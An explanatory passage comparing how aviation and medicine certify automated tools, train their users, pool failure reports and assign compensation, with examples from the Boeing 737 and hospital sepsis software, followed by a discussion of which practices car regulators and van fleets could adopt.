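| | Aviation | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | A national authority, partly through the manufacturer's employees | A regulator or approved body if the tool counts as a device, otherwise perhaps nobody |
| Who trains the user | The airline, to a standard the regulator sets for each type of aircraft | The hospital or supplier, often with no required standard for the tool |
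| Who sees failures across all users | Manufacturers and regulators, through required reports | Possibly the supplier, while each hospital sees its own |
| Who pays | The airline, the manufacturer and their insurers | In the US, insurers of clinicians and hospitals; in England, usually the health service |

Certification in both sectors can depend on people with a conflict of interest. In Britain, for example, manufacturers pay the private approved bodies that assess their higher-risk medical devices. Aviation's advantage is that nobody can sell an airliner without approval, whereas a medical software company can sometimes avoid review by designing its product to fit an exemption.

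The two fields differ more in training. A pilot must qualify on a type of aircraft and pass regular simulator checks, where an instructor can produce a failure she might never meet in flight. A doctor's licence covers a whole profession and does not require her to be able to spot a wrong answer from a particular sepsis model. But training requirements can also give manufacturers a reason to hide changes, as they did for Boeing, which tried to avoid simulator sessions.

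Pooled data helps only if somebody looks at it. Over 17 years, the 737 fleet had 25 cases of the stall warning activating during or soon after take-off, and KNKT thought these should have prompted Boeing to consider sensor failures. Hospitals have a harder time recognising failures. When software misses a patient's sepsis, the case looks like a late diagnosis by staff, so nobody may think to report the software.

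Aviation and medicine differ in who pays compensation. On international flights, an airline must compensate bereaved families up to a set limit without proof of fault, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Boeing accepted liability for the families' losses in the Ethiopian crash. In England the health service pays for negligence by hospital staff, so a doctor is less likely to become a financial liability sink, although she could still lose her licence. An American doctor usually has insurance, but lawsuits often name her as a defendant and may not name the software company.

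### What other sectors could adopt

Several of aviation's practices do not depend on who the user is, so they could also apply to cars. A car regulator could require manufacturers to disclose every function that steers or brakes without a command, and to run tests in which drivers face all the alerts that a real failure would cause. An independent investigator could study crashes involving automation without deciding who should pay. England already has a national body like this for healthcare, which investigates patient safety without assigning blame and protects what staff tell it.

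Other practices work only because they cover a fairly small number of licensed professionals. The US has more than 230 million licensed drivers. Giving each a two-hour simulator session once a year would take 460 million hours, the full-time work of about 230,000 instructors. Just culture would also be hard to extend to private drivers, who have no safety department to report to and may not notice their own mistakes.

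The delivery drivers fall between pilots and private drivers. Their employer could train them on one model of van, collect reports of lane-centring failures and promise not to punish honest mistakes, but it could not give them a pilot's years of training or a second person in the cab. For private drivers, the manufacturer has to do more through the design, for example by restricting where the system operates and collecting failure data automatically.
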